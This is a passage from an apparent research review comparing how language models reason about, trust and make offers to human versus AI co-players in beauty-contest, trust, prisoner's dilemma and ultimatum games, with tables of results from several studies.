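| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | ∞ |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 3 | 2 | 4 | ∞ | ∞ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | ∞ | ∞ |
| DeepSeek V3 | ∞ | 4 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3 | 3 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | ∞ | 2 | ∞ | 5 | ∞ |

All eight models reasoned further against LLMs than against humans. The results agree with Kim's for the two models in both experiments. Against AIs, OpenAI's o3 guessed 0 in both, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved closer to 0 without reaching it. In Kim's version, its median guess was 17 against humans and 5 against other AIs. The two prompts were worded quite differently, so the gap between guesses against humans and against AIs probably doesn't depend on Kim's exact wording.

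The expert label had much the same effect as the LLM label. Six of the eight models went straight to the equilibrium against experts. DeepSeek R1 and the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet went further against experts than against LLMs, and only Mistral Small 3.2 did the reverse. The prompt didn't say whether the experts were human or AI. The models therefore seem to respond to how skilled they think the opponent is, and the word "LLM" is one signal of skill.

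The column for an unspecified opponent shows that the models have different defaults. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Small 3.2 reasoned all the way to the equilibrium when the prompt didn't identify the opponent, but stopped earlier when it said the opponent was human. The others mostly treated an unspecified opponent much like a human, and changed their play when the prompt said the opponent was an LLM.

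Unlike Kim's prompts, this one states the number of participants, 11, so a model had no reason to picture a single opponent. But it also explains level-k reasoning and tells the model to use it, so the neat levels in the table are partly a product of the instructions. When the participants are labeled as humans, the prompt's total of 11 humans includes the model. A model might take that as a request to answer as a human would.

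### What the reasoning traces show

The traces suggest that role-play isn't the whole explanation, at least for some models. In a separate experiment, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli asked the same eight models to write out each step of their reasoning while playing against humans. They also changed the range to 1,250 to 8,761 and the target to 90 per cent of the average. The midpoint is about 5,006, and each further step of reasoning multiplies it by 0.9, giving 4,505, then 4,054, 3,649 and 3,284. The equilibrium is for everyone to choose 1,250.

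Six of the eight models most often stopped at level 3 or 4, while o3-mini usually reached level 9 and Mistral Small 3.2 usually stopped at level 1. Most of the models could go further when told that their opponents reasoned more deeply, so they hadn't stopped at the limit of their ability.

Some models worked out a higher level of reasoning than the one they used in their final answer. In one trace, the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated the level-4 answer of 3,285 but chose 3,650, on the grounds that most players would stop between levels 1 and 3. It reasoned past its final answer in 37 per cent of runs, compared with 28 per cent for the standard version and 21 per cent for o3. The other five models did so in at most 4 per cent. The traces from the first three models are fairly direct evidence that they chose lower-level answers because of what they expected from people.

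The traces also help explain why some models expected LLMs to reason only slightly more deeply than humans. These models reasoned that LLMs learn from human writing and would therefore play about one level deeper than people. The thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet expected most LLMs to reach level 3 or 4 and concluded that it should go one level further. This belief is more specific than the assumption that AIs are perfectly rational. A model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but asking for one had only a mild effect on how deeply the models reasoned.

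Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli also changed the opponent in the 11–20 money request game, which rewards undercutting the other player by one shekel. They report results for humans and experts but not for AIs, so we can't tell from this game whether the gap between humans and AIs extends beyond the beauty contest.

Depth of reasoning is also harder to infer from answers in the 11–20 game than in the beauty contest, where further reasoning always lowers the guess. In the 11–20 game, undercutting eventually stops being profitable, and in equilibrium players choose at random, asking for 20 with probability 5 per cent, 19 with 10 per cent, 18 with 15 per cent, 17 with 20 per cent, and 16 and 15 with 25 per cent each. Against players who choose this way, every request from 15 to 20 earns 20 shekels on average. For example, asking for 17 earns 17 shekels plus a 15 per cent chance of the 20-shekel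 bonus.

Several models chose within this range when they faced an expert. In one trace, o3-mini reasoned that all six requests were equally good and picked 15 as the conservative option. Counting steps down from 20 would suggest five levels of reasoning, but the model had switched to an equilibrium argument.

### "Human" is not one category

Kim's prompts mention "humans" without saying which ones. Alekseenko and colleagues show that models' guesses depend on which people the prompt describes. They recreated 16 beauty-contest settings from five earlier studies of people and had five models play each one 50 times, with a description of the original participants in the prompt. The table gives average guesses for four of these descriptions, all from games where the target was two-thirds of the average. The games with students and conference audiences had 18 players, and the other two had 24.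 The cognitive reflection test, or CRT, consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer.

| Model | First-year economics students | Game theory conference audience | People with low CRT scores | People with high CRT scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.1 | 20.5 | 30.4 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.7 | 21.6 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6 | 15.3 | 27.9 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.3 | 7.4 | 24.9 | 0.4 |
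| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9 | 0.7 | 23.1 | 0.5 |

Every model guessed lower against the more sophisticated group in both comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 24.5 points lower against people with high test scores than against people with low scores, a larger difference than the 19.6 points between its guesses against humans and other AIs in Kim's experiment.

Three of these models also played Kim's game, which allows a rough comparison, though the prompts differed. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 8.3 against other AIs in Kim's experiment and 8.5 against people with high test scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.4 against AIs and 0.4 against the high scorers. GPT-4o also guessed lower against the high scorers, averaging 12.6 against AIs and 8.6 against them. So these models don't expect all humans to reason less deeply than AIs. When the prompt says only "humans", they seem to treat them as ordinary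 people with no special training.

The models' guesses also depended on the described mood of their human co-players. In a three-player game with a target of 70 per cent of the average, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 25.4 against angry people and 9.8 against people who were neither angry nor sad. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.04 against the second group, although it had averaged 21 against plain "humans" in Kim's experiment. Describing people as neither angry nor sad was apparently enough for it to treat them as near-perfect reasoners.

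These guesses are hard to interpret because the prompt told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. A model that guesses 28 against people with low test scores may expect them to average 42, or it may be playing the part of someone with a low score. Alekseenko and colleagues explain that they wrote the prompt this way because human participants know who they are, while a model has to be told. But a prompt that described only the opponents would have given a cleaner measure of the model's beliefs about them.

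Their robustness checks don't solve this, because the rewritten prompts kept the instruction about equal ability, but they do show that most of the pattern holds when the wording changes. One version turned the game into a television challenge in which contestants put stones into a pot. Claude Sonnet 4's guesses then averaged 28.4 against people with low test scores and 5.1 against those with high scores. GPT-4o mini was less stable. When the original prompt was reworded with synonyms, it guessed slightly higher against high scorers (31.8) than against low scorers (30.7).

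The same study makes it less likely that models in Kim's experiment chose 0 because they pictured a single opponent, against whom 0 cannot lose. Alekseenko and colleagues collected 500 answers in two settings with exactly two players. They had GPT-4o classify the explanations, and it found none that gave this reason. If models overlook the argument when the prompt says there are two players, they probably weren't relying on it in Kim's game.

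### Models released in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Kim's experiment on models released in 2026. The nearest study is *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which covers Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. It describes opponents by how deeply they reason instead of calling them humans or AIs, so it tests whether models can respond to a given belief. Another condition does not describe the opponent, but the system prompt still describes the model as "a rational game-theory player", which could affect what it expects from its opponents.

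There is no clear trend among the newest models Kim tested that would help predict how their successors will guess. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both had a median guess of 0 against other AIs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released within weeks of Haiku 4.5, had a median of 9.

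## Do models expect humans to be more cooperative or trustworthy than AIs?

If a model expects AIs to reason further than humans do, it could expect them to cooperate either less or more. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, it should expect AIs to defect if it thinks they are clever and selfish, but it might expect them to cooperate if it thinks they are clever and considerate, because both players do better when both cooperate than when both defect.

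In some games, a model may be unable to predict what its co-player will do even if it is certain that the co-player is rational and selfish. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and catching a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 10 points to each hunter, a hare is worth 6, and hunting a stag alone earns nothing. A selfish hunter should hunt the stag if the other is more than 60 per cent likely to do the same. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, so either choice can be rational.

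*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) argues that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends less on players' altruism than on what they believe about each other's altruism and how well that belief survives doubt. Two players who would both like to cooperate may defect because each is unsure of the other. Economic models usually avoid this problem by assuming both players start with the same belief about how altruistic people are.

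Even people who reason well about strategy may expect AIs to cooperate. In the beauty contest run by Barak and Costa-Gomes, four students chose 0 because they thought chatbots tend to cooperate. Three of them were among the strongest strategic reasoners in the experiment.

Researchers therefore have to measure expected cooperation separately from expected depth of reasoning, but few have done so. None of the studies below collects the same model's estimates of both how likely a human is to cooperate and how likely an AI is. They mostly measure what models expect from humans, or from co-players the prompt doesn't identify.

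### What share of the money do models expect back?

Yan and colleagues estimated the "trustworthiness prior" of 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. This is the share of the tripled money that a model, before seeing anyone play, expects the second mover in a trust game to return.

The model first sees five past transactions in which first movers sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, and second movers received $75 in total. It also sees how much each second mover returned, and predicts the share that a new one would return, as a single number with no explanation. A program then generates five new transactions in which the chance of each dollar being returned equals the predicted share. The model sees only these new transactions and predicts again, and the process repeats for 30 rounds.

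Each prediction is a compromise between the five transactions and what the model expected beforehand. The original data soon wash out, because each round's data come from the previous prediction, while the model's prior expectation pulls on every round. For example, take a player whose prior has an average of 0.372 and a standard deviation of 0.114. In the statistical model that Yan and colleagues use, this player acts as if it had already seen second movers receive $17 and return $6.30. If the first five transactions show 90 per cent coming back, or $67.50 of the $75, its prediction is

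$$\frac{6.30 + 67.50}{17 + 75} \approx 0.80$$

The next predictions would be about 0.72 and 0.66, and later ones would settle around 0.37. Yan and colleagues ran 30 chains from each of nine starting shares between 0.1 and 0.9. The chains typically converged within 20 rounds.

The predictions match the full prior only if each one is a random draw from the model's updated belief. Yan and colleagues instead describe each prediction as the average of that belief. If so, the predictions still centre on the right share but vary too little, with about half the true variance in the example above. The average shares are therefore more reliable than the shapes of the distributions.

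The figures in the example, 0.372 and 0.114, are those for humans in a meta-analysis of trust games. Yan and colleagues call this distribution the human prior, but it describes what people returned, which may differ from what people expected. GPT-4.1's prior was closest to it, with a KL divergence of 0.130 (a measure of the difference between two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical). Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.2 predicted lower returns than people make. Some models, such as Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, had priors with two peaks, as if there were two types of second mover.

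These are probably expectations about humans. The prompt calls the players only "Player A" and "Player B", but it describes a behavioral economics experiment, refers to the player returning money as "he/she", and includes an instruction to imagine being a behavioral economist. GPT-4.1's answer may therefore be close to the human average because the trust-game literature was in its training data, and it might not use the same estimate when playing with its own money.

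Yan and colleagues checked whether GPT-4.1's prior predicts its behavior. They showed the model a single past transaction and had it play the second mover. Predictions based on its own prior had a typical error of 0.119, versus 0.127 for those based on the human data and 0.161 for those that treated every share as equally likely. The gain over the human data is small. The check also measures how much GPT-4.1 gives back, so it tests the model's own generosity as much as its expectations of others.

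### Warmth, competence and the AI persona

In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues gave the first mover a persona, such as an AI, a doctor, or a public figure like Malala Yousafzai or Mark Zuckerberg. GPT-4.1's average predicted share ranged from 0.298 to 0.447 across the personas.

One of the personas was an AI, but only as the player who sends the money. The result therefore shows what share GPT-4.1 expects a second mover to return to an AI, not what share it expects an AI to return. Yan and colleagues suggest that the differences between personas may reflect how much people trust them, but a second mover who returns money isn't trusting anyone, since nobody moves afterwards. Returning more to Yousafzai than to Zuckerberg looks more like liking or fairness. The paper shows the value for the AI persona only as a point on a chart, which makes it hard to compare how GPT-4.1 expects people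 to treat AIs and the other personas.

The explanation for the differences is more useful. Psychologists often describe stereotypes by two qualities: warmth, or how good someone's intentions seem, and competence, or how able they seem. Yan and colleagues wrote four personas that were high or low in each and fitted the equation

$$r = 0.184 + 0.161W + 0.017C + 0.086WC$$

where $r$ is the predicted share, and $W$ and $C$ are 1 for high warmth and high competence and 0 for low. A cold and incompetent first mover gets back 18 per cent. Making that person competent adds less than 2 points, while making them warm adds 16. A first mover with both qualities gets back 45 per cent.

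GPT-4.1 then rated the original personas from 0 to 1 for warmth and competence, and these ratings were put into the equation. Elon Musk, rated 0.40 for warmth and 0.99 for competence, has a predicted share of 0.30, while Mahatma Gandhi, rated 0.95 and 0.90, has a predicted share of 0.43. The equation accounted for 81 per cent of the variation between personas. GPT-4.1 supplied both the ratings and the shares, so this mainly shows that its stereotypes are consistent with one another.

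The equation also illustrates why an AI's reputation for intelligence has little effect on how others will treat it. For a persona rated 0.9 for competence, the predicted share is 0.25 if its warmth is 0.2 and 0.39 if its warmth is 0.8. If GPT-4.1 judged second movers the same way, whether it thinks AIs mean well would matter far more than how well it thinks they reason. Nobody has tested this, although it would only require putting the personas in the second mover's role.

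### Sending money to humans and AIs

An earlier study, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024), put both humans and AIs in the second mover's role. It tested models from 2023 and before, including GPT-4, several versions of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Each model played as 53 invented people with names, ages, jobs and backgrounds. Each persona started with $10 and wrote out its beliefs, desires and intentions before sending money. One GPT-4 persona expressed a strong belief in the goodness of humanity and sent all $10. Another, an analyst, noted that it knew nothing about the other player and sent $5.

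When the prompt said whether the second mover was a human or an LLM agent, most models sent more to humans. Vicuna-33b sent humans $0.40 more than it sent an unspecified player, and LLM agents $0.84 less. Xie and colleagues conclude that the models trust humans more than other AIs.

That conclusion rests on the amounts sent. The models had written down their beliefs, but Xie and colleagues use these texts to show that the models had understandable reasons for their decisions. They don't compare how much the models expected humans and AIs to return, so the difference in amounts sent may reflect generosity rather than expected returns.

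Two other experiments by Xie and colleagues suggest that willingness to give strongly affects how much GPT-4 sends. When the second mover could not return anything, GPT-4 still sent $6.30 on average, compared with $6.90 in the ordinary trust game, so the prospect of getting money back apparently added only 60 cents. In a similar experiment, it added $2.40 for people, who sent $3.60 without the possibility of a return and $6.00 with it. Xie and colleagues did not run the no-return version separately for co-players labeled as humans and as AIs, which would have helped explain the gap between the labels.

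In the other experiment, GPT-4 chose between a fixed sum and a risk with a 46 per cent chance of success. 72 per cent of the personas took the risk when success depended on another player's decision to reciprocate, compared with 21 per cent when it depended on a gamble. The prompt stated the probability in both cases, so GPT-4 probably didn't think success was more likely with the other player. It seems to have preferred relying on a player to relying on chance. A model could similarly prefer relying on humans to relying on AIs without expecting humans to be more cooperative or trustworthy.

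Another problem is that the models were role-playing humans. GPT-4, given a persona with a job and a home address, might send less to an LLM agent because it predicts such a person would distrust chatbots. The result is also old enough that the direction of the preference may have changed. By 2026, the trust ratings that Bo, Mok and Anderson collected no longer favoured human experts. Those ratings concerned reliability at particular tasks, though, and a model could rate AIs as accurate without expecting them to share money.

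### Stated probabilities of cooperation

Two studies have models state the probability that a co-player will cooperate. Both use a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second mover sees the first mover's choice before deciding. The first mover therefore needs to forecast how the second mover will respond to cooperation and to defection.

Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that they were playing an anonymous human. Each model answered 200 times, and each reply contained its choices in both roles and its two forecasts. Each player got 30 if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 5.

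In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) ran six versions of the game with different payoffs, 50 times each. They did the same with a simplified trust game in which the second mover either returns some money or keeps it all. Their prompt refers to "other subjects" without saying whether they are human. The table averages the six versions and includes each study's human comparison group.

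| Study and game | Player | Co-player label | Expects cooperation after cooperating | Expects cooperation after defecting | Cooperates as first mover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | GPT-3.5 | human | 59% | 69% | 24% |
| | GPT-4 | human | 65% | 59% | 88% |
| | People | human | 49% | 20% | 57% |
| Lu and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | GPT-4o | other subjects | 67% | 33% | 97% |
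| | o3-mini | other subjects | 6% | 5% | 1% |
| | o4-mini | other subjects | 14% | 12% | 2% |
| | People | other subjects | 28% | 11% | 30% |
| Lu and colleagues, trust game | GPT-4o | other subjects | 64% | n/a | 97% |
| | o3-mini | other subjects | 3% | n/a | 0% |
| | o4-mini | other subjects | 12% | n/a | 1% |
| | People | other subjects | 28% | n/a | 44% |

The trust-game rows deserve less weight because the printed prompt contradicts itself. According to the prompt, the second mover has no choice if the first mover goes left, but it also lists payoffs for the second mover's choices after that move.

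GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all expected more cooperation than people expected from one another. A revised version of the Bauer paper, *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?*, reports that GPT-4 Turbo was also too optimistic about humans. By contrast, OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini expected almost no cooperation.

Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and the reasoning models the same tasks and prompts, so the wording cannot explain the difference between them. o3-mini and o4-mini may work out that a selfish second mover would always defect, and report something close to that. GPT-4o could not work this out in writing because its answers were limited to 20 characters.

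The prompt from Lu and colleagues doesn't say whether the other subjects are humans or AIs, which may also affect o3-mini's predictions. In Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's beauty contest, o3-mini played as if unspecified opponents reasoned more deeply than humans, and it might similarly expect more cooperation if the prompt said "humans". But the prompt already describes an experiment with anonymous participants who receive private payments in dollars, so o3-mini may well have treated the other subjects as people. The prompt also tells the model to choose whatever it thinks will maximise its points, and a model may assume that the other subjects received the same instruction. By contrast, Bauer and colleagues deliberately gave their models no goal. Running the prompt with "other subjects" replaced by "humans", and again with "AI models", would show how much of the pessimism depends on who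 the co-player is.

GPT-4o's forecasts hardly depended on the payoffs. In the version where cooperation was least attractive, with payoffs of 45 for mutual cooperation and 90 for a lone defector, people expected 20 per cent of second movers to return cooperation. When those payoffs were 75 and 80, they expected 41 per cent. GPT-4o's forecast rose only from 63 to 68 per cent. It seems to have assumed that others generally cooperate, largely regardless of what they stood to gain. The prompt promised points for accurate guesses, but raising the value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 barely changed the forecasts.

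Sample answers in the prompt may have influenced GPT-4o too. One gave a forecast that 70 per cent of second movers would cooperate if the first mover cooperated and 40 per cent if the first mover defected, not far from GPT-4o's averages of 67 and 33. But o3-mini's forecasts were 6 and 5 with the same examples in its prompt, so the examples alone can't have determined the forecasts.

There is also some evidence that models project their own behavior onto others. Lu and colleagues adapted their instructions from an experiment with people. With the adapted instructions, GPT-4o cooperated after a defection 2 per cent of the time and predicted that others would do so 33 per cent of the time. With the original instructions, those figures rose to 95 and 57 per cent. GPT-4o made its forecasts after its choices in the same reply, so it may have adjusted them to fit.

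Bauer and colleagues found a similar pattern across runs of GPT-4. When it chose to return cooperation as second mover, it predicted that humans would do so 62 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 44 per cent when it chose not to. It chose not to in only 14 of the 200 runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. People also tend to expect others to act as they do, which psychologists call consensus bias. If models form predictions this way, their predictions about an AI could depend on how similar to themselves they judge it to be, and a cooperative model might predict more cooperation from AIs than from humans.

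### Studies that record only choices

Most experiments on cooperation record what the model does, but not what it expects the other player to do. For example, *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stag hunt prompt in which the model acts as a human playing ten rounds with another human. The model gives a thought and an action each round. Its thoughts might mention an expectation, but the prompt doesn't require one or include a question about the probability that the other player will cooperate.

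*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) has models play a public goods game and tells them that they are playing either another AI agent or themselves. It measures cooperation by how much they contribute, and it has no condition in which the co-player is labeled human. Shirado (2025) measures how much GPT-4o cooperates in a public goods game played in groups of four, with and without techniques that make it reason for longer. He suggests that reasoning could make models more selfish or could help them look past short-term individual gain.

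Choices might be an acceptable substitute for expectations if players cooperated about as often as they expected others to. This was roughly true of the people in Lu and colleagues' comparison. As first movers, 30 per cent of them cooperated, and they expected 33 per cent of others to. GPT-4o cooperated 97 per cent of the time but expected 53 per cent of others to, so inferring its expectations from its choices would have overestimated them by 44 percentage points.

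The error can also make two models look more different than they are. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave fairly similar forecasts of how often a human would return cooperation, 59 and 65 per cent, but GPT-4 cooperated more than three times as often as first mover. A researcher who looked only at cooperation rates would probably conclude that GPT-4 trusted people far more. The models differed much more in how they expected humans to respond to defection. GPT-3.5 expected humans to cooperate more after a defection than after cooperation, while GPT-4 expected them to cooperate less.

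## Do models expect humans to react more emotionally?

A responder who refuses an offer in the ultimatum game gives up money. People do this out of anger or spite, or because they think unfair offers ought to fail, and a proposer who expects this should offer more. Suppose there are 100 units to divide. If the responder accepts any positive offer, the proposer can offer 1 and keep 99. If the responder instead accepts 20 with probability 0.5 and 40 with probability 0.95, the proposer earns an average of 40 by offering 20 and 57 by offering 40, so a selfish proposer would offer 40 rather than 20.

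A model that offers more to humans than to AIs may therefore expect humans to refuse more often, or it may simply favor generosity toward people. Even a model that expects more refusals from humans need not expect more emotion. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) attributes human refusals to a mixture of spite and a wish to enforce fairness, and a person can act on these calmly. Emotion also plays a part. The experiments reviewed in *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) found that people refuse more low offers when in a bad mood and fewer when in a good mood. But a proposer who expects a refusal should make the same offer whatever the reason for it.

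There is very little direct evidence on whether models expect humans to react more emotionally than AIs. No one appears to have asked a model how likely a human and an AI are to refuse the same offer, or how angry each would be. The indirect evidence consists of the offers models make, the reasons they give, and their reactions to emotions a co-player has already shown.

### Offers to humans and to AIs

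Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, varied how they described the co-player in the ultimatum game. They tested GPT-5 mini and five open-weight models with $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 to divide, asking at least 50 times for each combination of model, stake and players. The model proposed a split either to "a person" or to "another artificial intelligence model". In other conditions, it advised a human proposer. They also asked the models for the lowest share they would accept as responders, or that a human responder should accept.

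The table shows offers by models playing for themselves, calculated from Araujo and Uhlig's regressions at about $316, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. The last two columns average all responder conditions, including advice to humans.

| Model | Offer to an AI | Offer to a human | Lowest acceptable share | Change in that share if the proposer is human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 30% | 50% | 16% | +6 points |
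| Gemma 3 27B | 28% | 20% | 12% | −3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 7% | 18% | 0.2% | +0.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 83% | 36% | +13 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | nearly 100% | 73% | 10% | −15 points |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 67% | 47% | +2 points |

Four of the six models offered humans more than they offered AIs. The DeepSeek model seems the most likely to have expected humans to be indignant at low offers. It offered people half at every stake, but its offers to AIs fell by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the stake, as if it expected an AI, but not a person, to accept a small share of a large sum. Gemma also offered AIs a smaller share as the stakes rose, but it offered humans a larger one. At $10 it offered humans much less than AIs, and at $10,000 it offered humans more.

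GPT-5 mini offered a person about 18 per cent when it played for itself, but in the advice conditions it told human proposers to offer another human only about 4 per cent. If its own offer came entirely from a belief about how readily people refuse, its advice should have been similar.

The belief explanation could still hold if GPT-5 mini expects people to be harsher on an AI that keeps the money. That expectation would be reasonable, since Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, found that people were more willing to accept unfair offers from an AI when its earnings might benefit another human. But the gap could equally reflect politeness towards people when GPT-5 mini plays for itself and loyalty to the user when it gives advice. Fu and colleagues also found that human proposers offer more to humans than to AI agents, which they attribute to weaker fairness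 and reciprocity towards AIs. Those are preferences rather than beliefs.

### What the responder data can show

The lowest share a model would accept is a fair guide to how a copy of it would respond, but it doesn't show what the model expects when it makes an offer. GPT-5 mini would accept almost anything, so 1 per cent would be enough for a copy of itself. It offered AIs 7 per cent, and the data don't show whether it doubted that other AIs would accept so little or wanted to leave them something.

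The data on human responders are weaker still, because the models said what a person *should* accept. Someone can advise a friend to accept any offer, however small, and still expect strangers to reject it. Five of the six models recommended a lower minimum to humans than they set for themselves. If that advice were a forecast, it would suggest that humans accept lower offers than the models do, which is the opposite of what most of the offers suggest.

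Araujo and Uhlig use these minimum shares to calculate how much money proposers forgo. If the responder's threshold is $\hat{P}_2$ out of a total $U$, the most a proposer can earn is $U - \hat{P}_2$. The forgone share is

$$\frac{(U-\hat{P}_2)-\pi_1}{U-\hat{P}_2}$$

where $\pi_1$ is what the proposer keeps if its offer reaches the threshold, and 0 if the offer falls short. For AI responders the threshold is the model's own average minimum. For humans, Araujo and Uhlig assume a threshold of 25 per cent. A proposer with $100 who offers a human $50 could have kept $75, so it forgoes a third of its possible earnings. One who offers $24 forgoes everything.

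When the models played for themselves, GPT-5 mini gave up 8 per cent by this measure against AIs and 60 per cent against humans. Gemma, Mistral and the smaller Llama also gave up more against humans, while the larger Llama gave up nearly everything against both. There is no such comparison for the DeepSeek model. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training models to be helpful and polite may have made them too generous to people.

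That fits Mistral and the smaller Llama, which offer humans far more than half. It doesn't fit GPT-5 mini, whose average offer to humans was below the 25 per cent threshold, so most of its loss must come from offers that were too low. If GPT-5 mini does expect people to refuse stingy offers, then on Araujo and Uhlig's assumption it underestimates how likely they are to do so. Gemma's offers to humans, which averaged 20 per cent, have the same problem.

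The sharp threshold exaggerates the cost of such offers. In the opening example, an offer of 20 still earns the proposer 40 on average, but this calculation would put those earnings at zero. Araujo and Uhlig later revised the paper, and the claim that models forgo more against humans no longer appears in the abstract.

### Offers that nobody can refuse

Taking away the responder's right to refuse makes it easier to isolate fear of refusal. This turns the ultimatum game into the dictator game, where the proposer's split is final. A proposer who gives more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game probably does so to avoid a refusal. Comparing a trust-game transfer with a gift follows the same logic.

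*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compares how much ten models gave in the two games, with stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Only five generally gave more in the ultimatum game, where the other player could refuse: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five gave less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered 37 per cent on average in the ultimatum game but gave even more in the dictator game, where the other player had no say, so its ultimatum offers don't look like caution about human anger.

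DeepSeek R1 is the clearest case of the opposite. It almost always gave nothing in the dictator game. Its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee, though it often offered more. In its reasoning traces, it worked out how little it could offer without risking a refusal. Most of what it gave away seems to have depended on what it expected from the responder.

The prompts' wording probably affected the results. Both prompts asked the model to respond as if it were human and stated that the smallest offer would leave it with the most money. The ultimatum prompt added a longer argument that a responder who wants money should accept anything, which may have led some models to give less weight to the risk of refusal. Polachek and colleagues also did not test an AI responder, so their results show which models seem to expect refusals, but not whether those models expect them more from humans than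 from AIs.

Language models have been able to predict human refusals for some time. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), the most capable model predicted that people would almost always accept offers of half or more and would rarely accept a tenth or less. The smaller models predicted about the same acceptance rate whatever the offer. This experiment is close to asking models for their beliefs about humans. Repeating it with AI responders would provide the missing comparison between humans and AIs.

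Models can also learn a responder's tolerance for low offers during play. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), GPT proposers played five rounds against responders instructed to be selfish or fair. The proposers were not told about these instructions, but they ended up offering less to the selfish responders, who refused less often.

### What models write about the responder

Araujo and Uhlig also read the reasons their models gave. Many of the generous offers came with the argument that refusal is the main danger and that giving more makes it less likely. When the models mentioned fairness, they most often treated it as a way to get the offer accepted. Araujo and Uhlig conclude in the abstract of their revised paper that these apparently altruistic offers reflect the risk of refusal.

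The models also predicted that AI responders might refuse offers. Mistral advised a human proposer to give an AI $9 out of $10 to make acceptance as likely as possible, though Mistral itself would have accepted about 47 per cent on average. Such an offer could backfire with people. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) notes that responders may see extreme generosity as manipulative. GPT-5 mini sometimes argued that a rational responder would accept any positive amount, and offered 1 per cent.

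Araujo and Uhlig group the reasons into altruistic, game-theoretic and norm-following types, but they do not count how often models describe humans or AIs as emotional. No study appears to have coded traces for words such as "emotional", "spiteful" or "fair" and compared the counts by co-player label.

The closest attempt is *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), which used two language models to code a sample of 3,195 written reasons from repeated games. The coders recorded whether a player considered how long the game would last and whether it modelled its opponent. They agreed on opponent modelling 87 per cent of the time. Many of the disagreements were over remarks such as "since they have cooperated, I will...", which one coder counted as modelling the opponent and the other often did not.

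Coding for emotion would have a similar problem. A model that writes "an equal split is fair" may be stating its own preference or predicting that the responder would resent anything less, and counting the word "fair" would not distinguish the two.

Researchers could count emotional words in explanations that models have already given. Kim asked for an explanation with every guess in the beauty contest, which should amount to 1,400 explanations against humans and 2,800 against AIs. But a low count there would mean little, because nobody has much reason to be angry in a guessing game. The reasons from Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games would be a better source.

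### Responding to displayed emotion

There is better evidence on how models react to someone who already looks angry than on whether they expect a person to get angry. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted co-player, introduced as a participant from an online pool. After each round, the model saw a picture of the co-player's virtual face with no caption.

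A co-player with a cooperative face showed joy after both players cooperated and regret after exploiting the model. One with a competitive face showed joy after exploiting the model and regret after mutual cooperation. A third version stayed neutral. The co-player also had a good, bad or unknown reputation, and followed either a generous or an extortionate strategy.

Before each new round, de Melo and colleagues asked the model how likely the co-player was to cooperate, on a scale from −50 to 50. They measured the effect of each factor by the share of variation it explains once the other factors are set aside. Facial expressions explained 8 per cent of the variation in expectations for the older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) and 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which reason before they answer. So both groups used the faces to predict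 what the co-player would do next, although the co-player's strategy affected their predictions far more.

The older models' choices broadly followed their expectations, and they cooperated less with competitive faces, but the faces had no significant overall effect on cooperation across the reasoning models. The table shows the final round against a generous co-player with an unknown reputation. Expectations run from 0 (certain defection) to 1 (certain cooperation).

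| Player | Expectation, cooperative face | Expectation, competitive face | Cooperated, cooperative face | Cooperated, competitive face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.95 | 100% | 100% |
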